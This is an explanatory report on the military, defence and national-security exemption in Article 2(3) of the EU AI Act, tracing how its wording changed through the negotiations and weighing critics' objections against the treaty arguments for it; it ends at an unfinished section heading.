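# The military and national-security exemption in the EU AI Act and its critics

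## What does the AI Act exempt, and how did the exemption come about?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and puts strict conditions on others, for both companies and public authorities. Article 2(3) fully exempts systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Digital-rights groups and some legal scholars object that this leaves the most dangerous uses of AI without the Act's safeguards. Defenders of the exemption answer that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that other law, including the international law of war, governs what armed forces do.

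### How the Act works

Three institutions make EU laws such as the AI Act. The European Commission, the Union's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the 27 national governments, each adopt a position and must then agree on a single text. They do much of the negotiating in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and the government holding it drafts the Council's compromises.

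The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty, which lawyers call a competence. The AI Act rests mainly on the competence over the internal market in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise the conditions for selling goods and services across borders. In legal form, the Act is therefore closer to product regulation than to a code of conduct for the state. The opening recitals of the adopted text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), add Article 16, on personal data, as a further basis for a few rules about policing, including limits on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database.

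Most of the duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a firm that builds a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses the tool. A public authority can be either. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell into the Union or if someone uses their system's output there.

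The Act's requirements depend on the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Commission says the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, will apply from December 2026.

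The Act's strictest rules after the bans apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score exams, decide on credit or support law enforcement and border control. Providers must manage risks, check each system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale, make human oversight possible and, for many uses, enter the system in an EU database. Public bodies must generally assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it. Neither these requirements nor the bans apply to exempt systems.

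### The three sentences of Article 2(3)

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the official consolidated text of July 2026, in which Article 2(3) runs to three sentences.

The exemption's opening sentence says that the Act "does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law" and that in no event may it affect the member states' competences "concerning national security". This holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task, so a government's competence is still protected when it hires a private company to do security work. The sentence does not set the limits of that competence, and national security is not among the dozens of terms defined in Article 3. In EU law the phrase means, roughly, protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against seriously destabilising threats. It is narrower than public security,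 which covers policing and protection from crime more widely. The Act's definition of law enforcement expressly includes preventing threats to public security, so the Act still applies to police work of that kind.

The next sentence is about systems, and it does most of the work. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" companies market them, or anyone puts them into service or uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Several parts of this need care:

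- The test is purpose, and it can apply at the sale, at the first supply for use or during the use itself. A system does not have to meet it at every stage.
- "Where and in so far" makes the exclusion divisible. The same software can be outside the Act in one customer's hands and inside it in another's.
- The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so an army need not adapt a commercial product before its use of the product is exempt.
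- It also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service stands where the service would stand. By the same logic a defence ministry gains nothing from its name: software that it buys to sort applications for office jobs has no obvious military purpose.

The Commission's summary in *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for the three purposes, but the article does not mention design. If a company designs an image-recognition product for farmers and an army uses it only to find targets, the army's use is exempt.

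The last sentence exempts systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the Union, if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would otherwise apply to these systems, because Article 2(1) covers foreign providers and deployers when their system's output is used in the EU. For example, a company outside the Union that ran satellite images through its own model and sent the results to a European defence ministry might have had to comply.

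### The justifications in Recital 24

*Recital 24* of the AI Act, whose official wording is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives separate justifications for excluding military and defence systems and for excluding national-security systems. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the rules and guide their interpretation but do not impose duties.

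The lawmakers justified exempting military and defence systems by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the special character of national and common EU defence policy. Public international law governs that policy, and they considered that law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

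For national security they again cited Article 4(2), along with the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that apply to it. They did not rely on international law here. The law of war is supposed to replace the AI Act when an army's targeting system puts someone at risk, but a person watched by a domestic intelligence service has only whatever protection that country's law provides, which varies from country to country. The case for the military exclusion therefore does not automatically extend to national security, even though the article treats the two alike. Whether the treaties require either exclusion is a separate dispute. The recital also sets rules for systems with mixed or changing purposes, and these rules decide many borderline cases.

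### How the wording changed

One sentence in the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention national security. A recital tied the exclusion to uses under the "exclusive remit" of the Common Foreign and Security Policy, the EU's separate framework for foreign and defence matters, in which the member states decide mostly by unanimity.

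A national army acting on its own government's orders is not obviously acting under an EU policy, so this condition, read literally, might have left most military activity outside the exclusion. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigns for civic freedoms, also notes that the treaty provisions on that policy do not define "military purposes". They refer instead to military assets, military means, and operations with "military or defence implications". The group asked whether a force that used remote biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be exempt, and the proposal gave no clear answer.

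After eighteen member states sent written comments on the early articles, the Slovenian Council presidency circulated a partial compromise on 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The presidency described the explicit exclusion of national security as the main change to the law's scope and justified it by citing Article 4(2) TEU. It did not name the governments that had asked for the change. It also replaced the recital's link to the Common Foreign and Security Policy with the argument from public international law. Both justifications in today's Recital 24 go back to this draft.

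A year later the Council widened the exemption further. National ambassadors settled its negotiating position, known as the general approach, on 18 November 2022, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemption to "the will of a number of Member States". The new text added defence to the list, introduced the clause about the type of entity and the exception for foreign systems, and dropped the word "exclusively". The law would not apply "if and insofar" as a system served "activities concerning military, defence or national security". "Insofar" still set a limit, but this version gave governments the broadest exemption of any.

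Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Parliament probably proposed no amendment to Article 2(3) and left the Commission's military-only sentence in place. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 24 November, sets the institutions' texts side by side and has a blank cell for Parliament on this paragraph, while it marks deletions elsewhere with the word "deleted".

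Parliament's resistance to the Council's version is better documented. Negotiators failed to agree on the law's scope at the third trilogue, in early October 2023, or on the prohibitions and police powers at the fourth, on 24 October. In the November note, the presidency, by then held by Spain, told the ambassadors that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. The presidency still thought it "imperative to spell out this exception", because doubts might persist about what national security covers.

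Its solution was to split the paragraph. One part, which borrowed a little from the EU's recent Data Act, would preserve the member states' competences over "public security or national security". The other would exclude systems used for military and defence activities. National security would therefore no longer be an excluded purpose, only a competence. However, the mention of public security could have widened the exemption, because public security includes ordinary policing and police forces could have used the phrase to argue against applying much of the Act to them.

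The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023. *The Member States' Wish List*, an article by Henning on the German news site netzpolitik.org, published a text that the Council had presented during the session. The text no longer included public security, and it restored the word "exclusively". However, its sentence on systems covered only those used "exclusively for military or defence purposes", and its sentence on foreign output also mentioned only military and defence.

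The final law mentions national security in both places, which changes what an intelligence service would have to argue to escape the Act. Under the Council's December text, the service would have had to show that applying the Act to its software affected a national competence. A critic could have replied that safety rules for a commercial product leave that competence intact. The final wording excludes the software itself if its purpose is exclusively national security, so that reply no longer works, at least on the text of the Act alone.

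| Version | Purposes that take a system out of the Act | "Exclusively" | Separate clause on state competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | None |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Military, national security | Yes | None |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | No amendment recorded; probably military only | Probably yes | None recorded |
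| Spanish presidency draft, November 2023 | Military, defence | No | Public security, national security |
| Council trilogue text, December 2023 | Military, defence | Yes, except for foreign output | National security |
| Final law, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Yes | National security |

It is unclear who put national security back, and in exchange for what. According to another Agence Europe report, negotiators spent Friday 8 December on prohibited practices and national security, on which the Council "seemed to have the upper hand". They reached a deal shortly before midnight. But Henning also quoted the director of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, who warned that officials would settle some points only at the "technical level" in the following weeks. The national-security wording could have entered the text at either stage. In March 2024, the European Parliament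 approved the resulting text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### What the Council's internal documents show

Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, published the fullest account of the governments' role in the exemption. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and interviewed people who took part in the negotiations.

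According to minutes that journalists obtained, France's representative told a meeting on 18 November 2022 that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs." At a later meeting, which the journalists do not date, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

*Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also described a group of countries "led by France" as asking for a broad exemption during the final talks. It seems well established that France led the defence of the exemption and that a good number of governments supported it.

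The Slovenian presidency, not France, put the national-security exclusion into the Act, a year before the ambassadors settled the general approach on 18 November 2022. By then the wording was the Council's own and France was defending it; the French representative spoke of maintaining an exclusion. Much of the rest of the article concerns exceptions within the Act for police and border authorities, such as those for emotion recognition and predictive policing. France's written request of 24 November 2023 to keep the possibility of searching for people by signs of religious or political belief also concerns these exceptions. These documents show that governments wanted wide powers for their police, but they contain little about Article 2(3), under which the Act's rules do not apply at all.

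The anonymous sources need similar care. One, from the European Parliament, said of the fight over the exemption, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." This is decent evidence of how someone on Parliament's side saw the outcome, and it agrees with the presidency's note and Agence Europe's report, but it doesn't establish who proposed the final wording or what Parliament received in return. A jurist with the conservative EPP group told the journalists that Article 2(3) "goes against every Constitution", but an unexplained opinion from an unnamed source doesn't settle whether the exemption is lawful. An official who was in the room said the exhausted negotiators turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, which may help explain why the record of the bargain is so thin.

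Maggiore and her colleagues concluded that no restrictions on surveillance in public spaces remain where a state invokes national security. This is roughly right about the AI Act's own rules for systems used exclusively for national security, but it goes too far as a description of the law in general. They themselves quote Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, who objected that an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

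### The 2026 amendments

The EU has since amended the Act once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications called the digital omnibus, and the part on AI became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026. In Article 2, the regulation replaces paragraph 2, on products covered by other EU safety laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection, and adds a paragraph 13 to reduce overlaps with product legislation. It does not change paragraph 3, which contains the exemption. The paragraph's wording on national competences and excluded purposes in the July 2026 text matches the 2024 version reproduced in *Article 2*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which carries Parliament's announcement of the May 2026 political deal, does not include the exemption among the agreed changes.

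The omnibus did change the rules that exempt systems don't have to follow. It added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and it postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to systems in listed fields such as biometrics, law enforcement and border management from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a police force that buys a high-risk system does not face them either, so the exemption matters mainly for the prohibited practices.

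## Does the exemption leave the most dangerous uses of AI unregulated?

The critics' main argument has four steps:

1. The AI Act sets its rules according to how much a use of AI threatens people's safety and fundamental rights.
2. Military and national-security uses can threaten both more than almost any other use. They can get people killed or put a whole population under watch.
3. The exemption removes these uses because of their purpose, however great the risk.
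4. The Act's protection is therefore missing where people need it most.

The argument describes the structure of the law correctly. The European Commission says the Act bans certain uses because they violate fundamental rights, yet a government may use such a system if its purpose is exclusively national security. Software that plans fuel deliveries for an army and software that picks its targets are exempt on the same terms. It is less clear how much protection the Act would give in these fields if it applied, and whether a use outside the Act is "unregulated".

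### What stops applying

An exempt system is not subject to the Article 5 bans or any of the duties for high-risk systems, including the fundamental-rights assessment and registration in the EU database. It is also exempt from supervision by national authorities, which can demand documents, order a system off the market and receive complaints from the public.

The exemption removes specific safeguards on surveillance. Police may use real-time facial recognition in a public square only for a few listed purposes and, except in urgent cases, only after a judge or an independent authority agrees. An intelligence service that runs the same cameras exclusively for national security doesn't have to meet either condition under the Act. In its 2022 position paper *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) warned that prohibited systems could easily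 be "resuscitated" or "recycled" by governments for national security.

Weapons and target selection do not appear in the Act's prohibitions (Article 5) or in its list of high-risk fields. Repealing the exemption would therefore not forbid autonomous weapons, and it probably would not classify them as high-risk either. To regulate them, lawmakers would have had to write new rules for combat, and the critics' amendments did not include any.

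Many military uses of AI fall between these cases and do not involve weapons. Fanucci and Connolly, in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, list several, including software that sorts applicants for defence agencies, tools that train military personnel and measure their progress, and facial recognition at borders to detect enemy infiltrators. Fanucci is a legal adviser at ECNL, and Connolly is a researcher at Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. They point out that these tools can violate privacy or discriminate without killing anyone, and they cite an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men. The Act already treats the sorting of job applicants and many uses of biometrics as high-risk, so its categories fit these military uses well.

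### What the critics asked for

ECNL published its amendment while the Council was still discussing the Slovenian presidency's text. EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) lists the seven organisations that endorsed the amendment, including EDRi itself (a network of European digital-rights groups), the campaign group Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19.

The amendment addressed military use and national security in separate sentences. The military sentence kept an exclusion for systems "developed or used exclusively for operations having military or defence implications", but limited it to operations that military forces carry out under the exclusive remit of the Common Foreign and Security Policy. Restoring this condition, which the Slovenian presidency had just removed, might have brought most national military activity under the Act. However, ECNL's draft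 recital justified the exclusion by pointing to the member states' own defence policies as well as the EU's, so it is unclear how narrow ECNL meant the exclusion to be. The recital also added humanitarian law and human rights law to the rules that armed forces must follow.

The sentence on national security provided that any exemption would be "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities that EU law governs, but it did not itself create an exemption. In its explanation, ECNL went further and asked for a test of strict necessity and proportionality, under which a government would have to show that it needed the exemption and that the gain justified the effect on people's rights. But ECNL left this test out of the wording it proposed for Article 2(3) and did not say who would apply it. A regulator could apply it before a system goes into use, while a court would usually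 do so only afterwards.

ECNL also argued, without relying on rights, that the Act's requirements are "very basic" and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as its maker specified. A security service has at least as much reason as a bank to want this. The Act already makes some allowance for secrecy, which is the obvious objection to applying these requirements to security services. Police and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public can't see.

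In September 2023 Fanucci and Connolly asked that there be no blanket exemption, even for military systems, and called for risk and impact assessments before deployment and throughout use. EDRi published a summary of their article, *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), which warned of a "huge regulatory gap".

On 29 November 2023, a week before the last trilogue, fifteen organisations wrote to the Council, including EDRi, Access Now, ECNL, Amnesty International and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR). Their letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (ENAR, 2023), called a blanket exemption for national security "an unjustifiably broad loophole". They asked the Council to avoid "arbitrary exemptions" for national security, migration control and law enforcement, and to ban remote biometric identification in public places completely.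 The groups were mainly contesting surveillance at this decisive stage, and their letter did not mention military systems.

The final text disappointed EDRi and Access Now. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, told Computer Weekly in *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* that the exemption gave countries and companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card" to ignore the whole law. That criticism is fair for a system that serves only national security, but a company that sells the same product to a police force must still comply for that sale. In the same article, Access Now's analyst Caterina Rodelli focused on police and migration authorities, to which the Act does apply, though with lighter duties. Access Now's clearest demands on Article 2(3) are those it made jointly, in the 2022 amendment and the 2023 letter.

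Since then, part of the campaign has turned to national governments. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) is a guest article by the network's Slovenian affiliate, Danes je nov dan. The group fears that authorities could put a protest under AI surveillance by citing national security. It asked Slovenia to adopt a protocol that narrowly defines such uses, to list every public-sector AI system, including those for national security, in a public register, and to immediately suspend any system that violates fundamental rights. A member state can do all of this without an amendment to the AI Act.

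EDRi's own demand in 2026 was broader. Its policy adviser, Aljosa Ajanovic, wanted "meaningful prohibitions, safeguards, oversight and human rights protections" for AI in military and national-security settings themselves (Besliu, 2026, *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*). In 2022 EDRi had endorsed a text that kept an exclusion for military operations. Ajanovic did not say whether the new rules should come through the AI Act or another law.

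### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, lobbied on the AI Act for years and also campaigns against autonomous weapons, but it has kept the two subjects apart. The *About us* page of its website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons as separate priorities in Europe.

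Three of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) policy papers on the Act do not mention Article 2(3). *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) covers ten subjects, from general-purpose AI to whistleblowers, but not the exemption. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) has a section called "Loopholes", but it concerns a clause that would have let makers of general-purpose AI avoid their duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions. The paper mentions national security only as something that AI could endanger, for example by helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. In its *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024), FLI described the Act as "a done deal" and asked for money, staff and guidance to carry it out. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) puts this work under the heading "Advancing Civilian AI Governance".

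FLI has said much more about weapons. Its *FLI position on autonomous weapons* insists that a human must take part in any decision to take a life, but accepts many other military uses of AI, such as missile defence. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, responded in the *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "should be prohibited by the US and globally". He also wanted lawmakers to ban domestic mass surveillance of US citizens, because people's rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. He did not mention the AI Act. More recently, according to its project page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI cosponsored a forum in New York where government leaders called for negotiations on a weapons treaty. On this evidence,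 FLI supports a treaty on autonomous weapons but has not joined the demand to narrow the exemption.

### The law that still applies

"Unregulated" is too strong, as some critics acknowledge. Fanucci and Connolly wrote that they were not claiming "that no rules whatsoever would apply", since each state can still make its own. But they doubted that separate national rules would work, because defence policies are interconnected and have effects across borders. Several other bodies of law also apply, though each leaves some uses uncovered.

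In armed conflict, international humanitarian law binds an army whatever technology it uses. The army must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which every EU member state has joined, also requires a state to examine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it. Like the AI Act's checks, this review takes place before any harm occurs. However, the state reviews its own weapon and does not have to publish the result.

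States also disagree about what humanitarian law requires of AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI, describes the work of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group agrees that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. But Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross think existing law requires human control and judgment, while the United States sees these only as useful guidance. More than ten years of talks have produced no binding rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to urge the group to finish the elements of an agreement. Seven states abstained, including Poland, an EU member.

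Outside armed conflict, the European Convention on Human Rights matters more. It binds every EU member state, including its intelligence services. A government may interfere with privacy to protect national security, but only where the law provides for it and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the Convention, partly because no independent body authorised it. The Convention can therefore limit secret surveillance, but a ruling may come late. The first applicants had complained in 2013, after a leak revealed the programme, and Britain had replaced the law by the time of the judgment.

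National constitutions work in a similar way. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect fundamental rights even when it monitors foreigners abroad. Such a ruling can force a parliament to rewrite the law for a whole agency, which goes further than a safety check on one product. But it protects people only against that state, and someone must first find out enough to sue.

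The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has much the same gap as the AI Act. It does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its recitals give national security as an example. However, the Court of Justice has limited how far governments can rely on national security when they make companies hand over data. National privacy laws may also fill part of the gap.

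Procurement rules come closest to the AI Act's technical requirements. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, told Besliu that defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is a good answer to the claim that nobody tests weapons. But armies set these standards for their own purposes, and people harmed by the systems generally cannot rely on them. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX replied that military AI changes constantly and would need continuous monitoring.

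EU law contains one rule about AI weapons, and it only restricts funding. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. A member state can still build such a weapon at its own expense. The Brussels think tank CEPS complained before the trilogues that the EU does not prohibit the use of autonomous weapons, although Parliament had passed resolutions about them in 2014, 2018 and 2021. No EU institution tracks what happens to a system once the fund's project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is an instrument for research and development "and does not go further than that".

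The critics' best reply is that the remaining law either acts after the harm or lacks rules written for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) calls Article 2(3) a "double blind spot" for this reason. Humanitarian law applies in war in principle but has no specific provisions on decisions by algorithm. For domestic uses, the think tank argues that France and its allies made a political choice to keep the EU out. The critics' reply is stronger for domestic surveillance, because the AI Act already has rules that would fit it and humanitarian law offers no substitute.

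The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the case for leaving military AI to purely national rules "increasingly feeble", because the technology has effects across borders and EU countries already cooperate through the defence fund. The Centre for Future Generations adds that in 2025 NATO acquired a version of Maven, a targeting system made by the US company Palantir, and that the alliance's European members now use it. Shared equipment makes shared rules more useful, but it does not show that the AI Act should contain them.

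### Attempts at international rules

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty on AI while the EU was negotiating the Act. Campaigners feared that both texts would leave out the same uses. In July 2023, EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* called for a treaty without blanket exemptions for defence or national security. In March 2024, the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), signed by more than 90 organisations according to AlgorithmWatch, repeated the demand and added that the treaty should cover companies and public bodies equally.

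The negotiators kept the exemptions in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also exempts much research and development. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national-security provision as a blanket exemption, which applies whatever type of entity does the work, as in the AI Act.

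The convention exempts security activities on the understanding that they comply with international human rights law. This adds little for European governments, because the European Convention on Human Rights already binds them. It could matter more for the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, which are not bound by the European convention. ECNL (2023) pointed out that these countries were taking part in the negotiations and could join the treaty.

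Governments have also tried voluntary commitments. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, according to the Centre for Future Generations. About 60 had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. The United States and China did not endorse the 2026 document, which was more practical than its predecessor but isn't binding. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) had blamed geopolitical tensions and differing strategic interests for the lack of agreement on global rules. The AI Act's lawmakers called international law the more appropriate framework for military AI, but states have not yet added binding rules on AI to it.

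### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. The Centre for Future Generations says the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls, and uses it to introduce its criticism of Article 2(3).

Whether AI contributed is disputed. The Pentagon has confirmed that it used AI tools in the war, and more than 120 members of Congress asked what part the tools played in choosing targets. In spring 2026 the Centre for Future Generations wrote that investigations pointed to human failure rather than AI.

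The exemption made no difference in Minab, whatever part AI played in the strike. The US forces did not use an AI system or its output in the Union, so the Act would not have governed the strike even without Article 2(3). The case is relevant to Europe only by analogy, because European armies also use a version of Maven. If one of them relied on it to choose a target, the exemption would apply, and humanitarian law would have to regulate the decision.

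## Do the EU treaties require the exemption?

The EU can narrow the exemption only if the treaties give it power over the systems concerned. Defenders of the exemption say the treaties do not, and that Article 2(3) only records a limit that would apply anyway. If the defenders are right, the critics need a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify. Otherwise, the exemption was the lawmakers' choice and they could change it.

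### The defenders' argument

The EU has only the powers conferred on it, and the member states keep the rest. Article 4(2) TEU also requires the Union to respect the states' essential functions, including defending their territory, and provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Defenders of the exemption read "sole" to mean that the EU has no share in this responsibility and cannot gain one indirectly through an internal-market measure that treats an intelligence service's software as a product. As background to this caution, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that statutes gradually replaced secret executive decrees as the basis for intelligence work only after the Cold War.

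Defence has a further protection because it belongs to the Common Foreign and Security Policy, where governments decide mostly by unanimity and cannot adopt legislation, and the Court of Justice has little jurisdiction. Under Article 114, a qualified majority of governments can outvote the rest, and Parliament has an equal say. If the EU could regulate targeting software through product-safety law, a government could be outvoted on how its army fights. Article 40 TEU is meant to prevent this by barring the institutions from using their other powers to encroach on foreign and defence policy.

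Article 346 TFEU lets states protect their essential security interests in the arms trade and withhold sensitive information. The AI Act's supervisors can demand technical documents, and those describing an army's targeting system would be valuable to an enemy.

This argument is serious, but its parts do not all support the same conclusion. The treaty rules on defence policy and arms have little to do with a domestic intelligence service, and the main court rulings on national security concern telephone records, not weapons.

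### What the Court of Justice decided on national security

Governments have already made the broad national-security argument in court. In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications or pass it to the authorities. *Towards a European Court of Fundamental Rights* (Tuchtfeld, 2020) recounts that nine governments, including France, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, objected to applying the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on the confidentiality of communications. They argued that applying it would deprive Article 4(2) of all practical effect.

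The Court disagreed in *La Quadrature du Net*. It accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held at paragraph 99 that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

Paragraphs 101 to 104 then distinguish cases by who processes the data. If a law obliges a telecoms company to store data or hand it over, EU law governs the company's processing of that data. If a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on a company, the directive does not apply, and the limits on the state come mainly from the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

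Tuchtfeld concluded that the Court had reduced the national-security exception to an "absolute minimum", because private companies help with most digital surveillance. That is fair for interception and data retention, but the Court still let governments order the storage of everyone's communications data for a limited time to counter a serious threat to national security. It did not allow this for fighting ordinary crime. EU law can therefore apply to national security and still give governments more room there than in policing.

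Part of the ruling concerned a French law that allowed the state to make telecoms companies run automated analysis, something close to AI, across their networks to look for patterns that might reveal terrorism. The Court permitted this only against a serious and genuine threat, with review by a court or independent body. The models had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human had to check each positive result before the authorities acted against anyone. These conditions resemble the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight, but they come from the ePrivacy Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would still bind a telecoms company that had to run such a system today, even if Article 2(3) exempted the system from the AI Act.

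### Does the exemption contradict the ruling?

The Council responded to the Court by trying to change the legislation. In February 2021 it adopted a position on a planned ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. The position excluded national-security and defence activities "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", expressly including private operators acting at a public authority's request. In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024) think the Court's rulings most likely prompted the similar clause in the AI Act too, and describe France as particularly dissatisfied with the rulings.

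*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou 2024) criticises the AI Act's version of the clause, which applies "regardless of the type of entity". The Court had distinguished purely governmental activity from activity that involves private companies, but the Act treats the two alike. Vogiatzoglou argues that this contradicts the case law, which overrides the Act because it is part of EU primary law (the level of the treaties). The article rightly qualifies this claim with "arguably".

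Paragraph 99 interprets the treaties, but the distinction between companies and the state in paragraphs 101 to 104 comes from the Court's reading of a directive. The ePrivacy Directive applies to telecoms companies, and one of its articles lets states restrict the rights it grants for reasons of national security. The Court reasoned that this article would be pointless if all such restrictions were already outside the directive. The AI Act covers AI companies in general, but it expressly excludes systems they supply exclusively for national security.

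The Court had also dealt with a similar exclusion in 2006, when it held that the data-protection directive then in force did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to the US border authorities. In *La Quadrature du Net* it distinguished that case because the old directive had excluded security-related processing in general terms, regardless of who carried it out. Article 2(3) does much the same. The Court did not suggest that the older exclusion had violated the treaties.

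EU lawmakers may generally give a law a narrower scope than the treaties allow, as long as they have objective reasons. In 2008 the Court upheld the EU's emissions-trading scheme even though it covered steelmakers and left out the chemical industry. The Court could ask for objective reasons for the AI Act's exemption too, but the operational needs cited in Recital 24 would probably do much to satisfy it.

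Even if the Court's line did bind the legislature, many systems would still fall outside EU law. The telecoms companies in the 2020 cases had a legal duty to help the state, whereas a company that sells software to an intelligence service has no such duty and may never handle the data. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou accept that, on this approach, EU law does not cover a security agency's use of Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware that gives complete access to a phone. They call the Court's reasoning "far from robust" and criticise it for depending on interpretations of particular EU laws.

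They propose making the application of EU law depend on the person under surveillance, not on the company involved. This would close the Pegasus gap but would be a considerable change. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and it cannot give the Union new powers. Scholars disagree about whether EU standards on fundamental rights can apply to security agencies. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou cite Hielke Hijmans, who thinks they could in principle, and Eleni Kosta, who reads the case law as excluding the Charter where Article 4(2) applies.

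Vogiatzoglou's argument is more persuasive against the justification for the exemption than against its validity. After *La Quadrature du Net*, Article 4(2) alone cannot explain why a private company's product must be exempt. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) mentions the entities that states entrust with a task, but this cannot enlarge the states' competence, because a regulation cannot amend the treaties. Data-protection law also continues to apply to companies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, made the same point in 2021 about the planned ePrivacy Regulation.

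### Can the EU regulate the sale of military AI?

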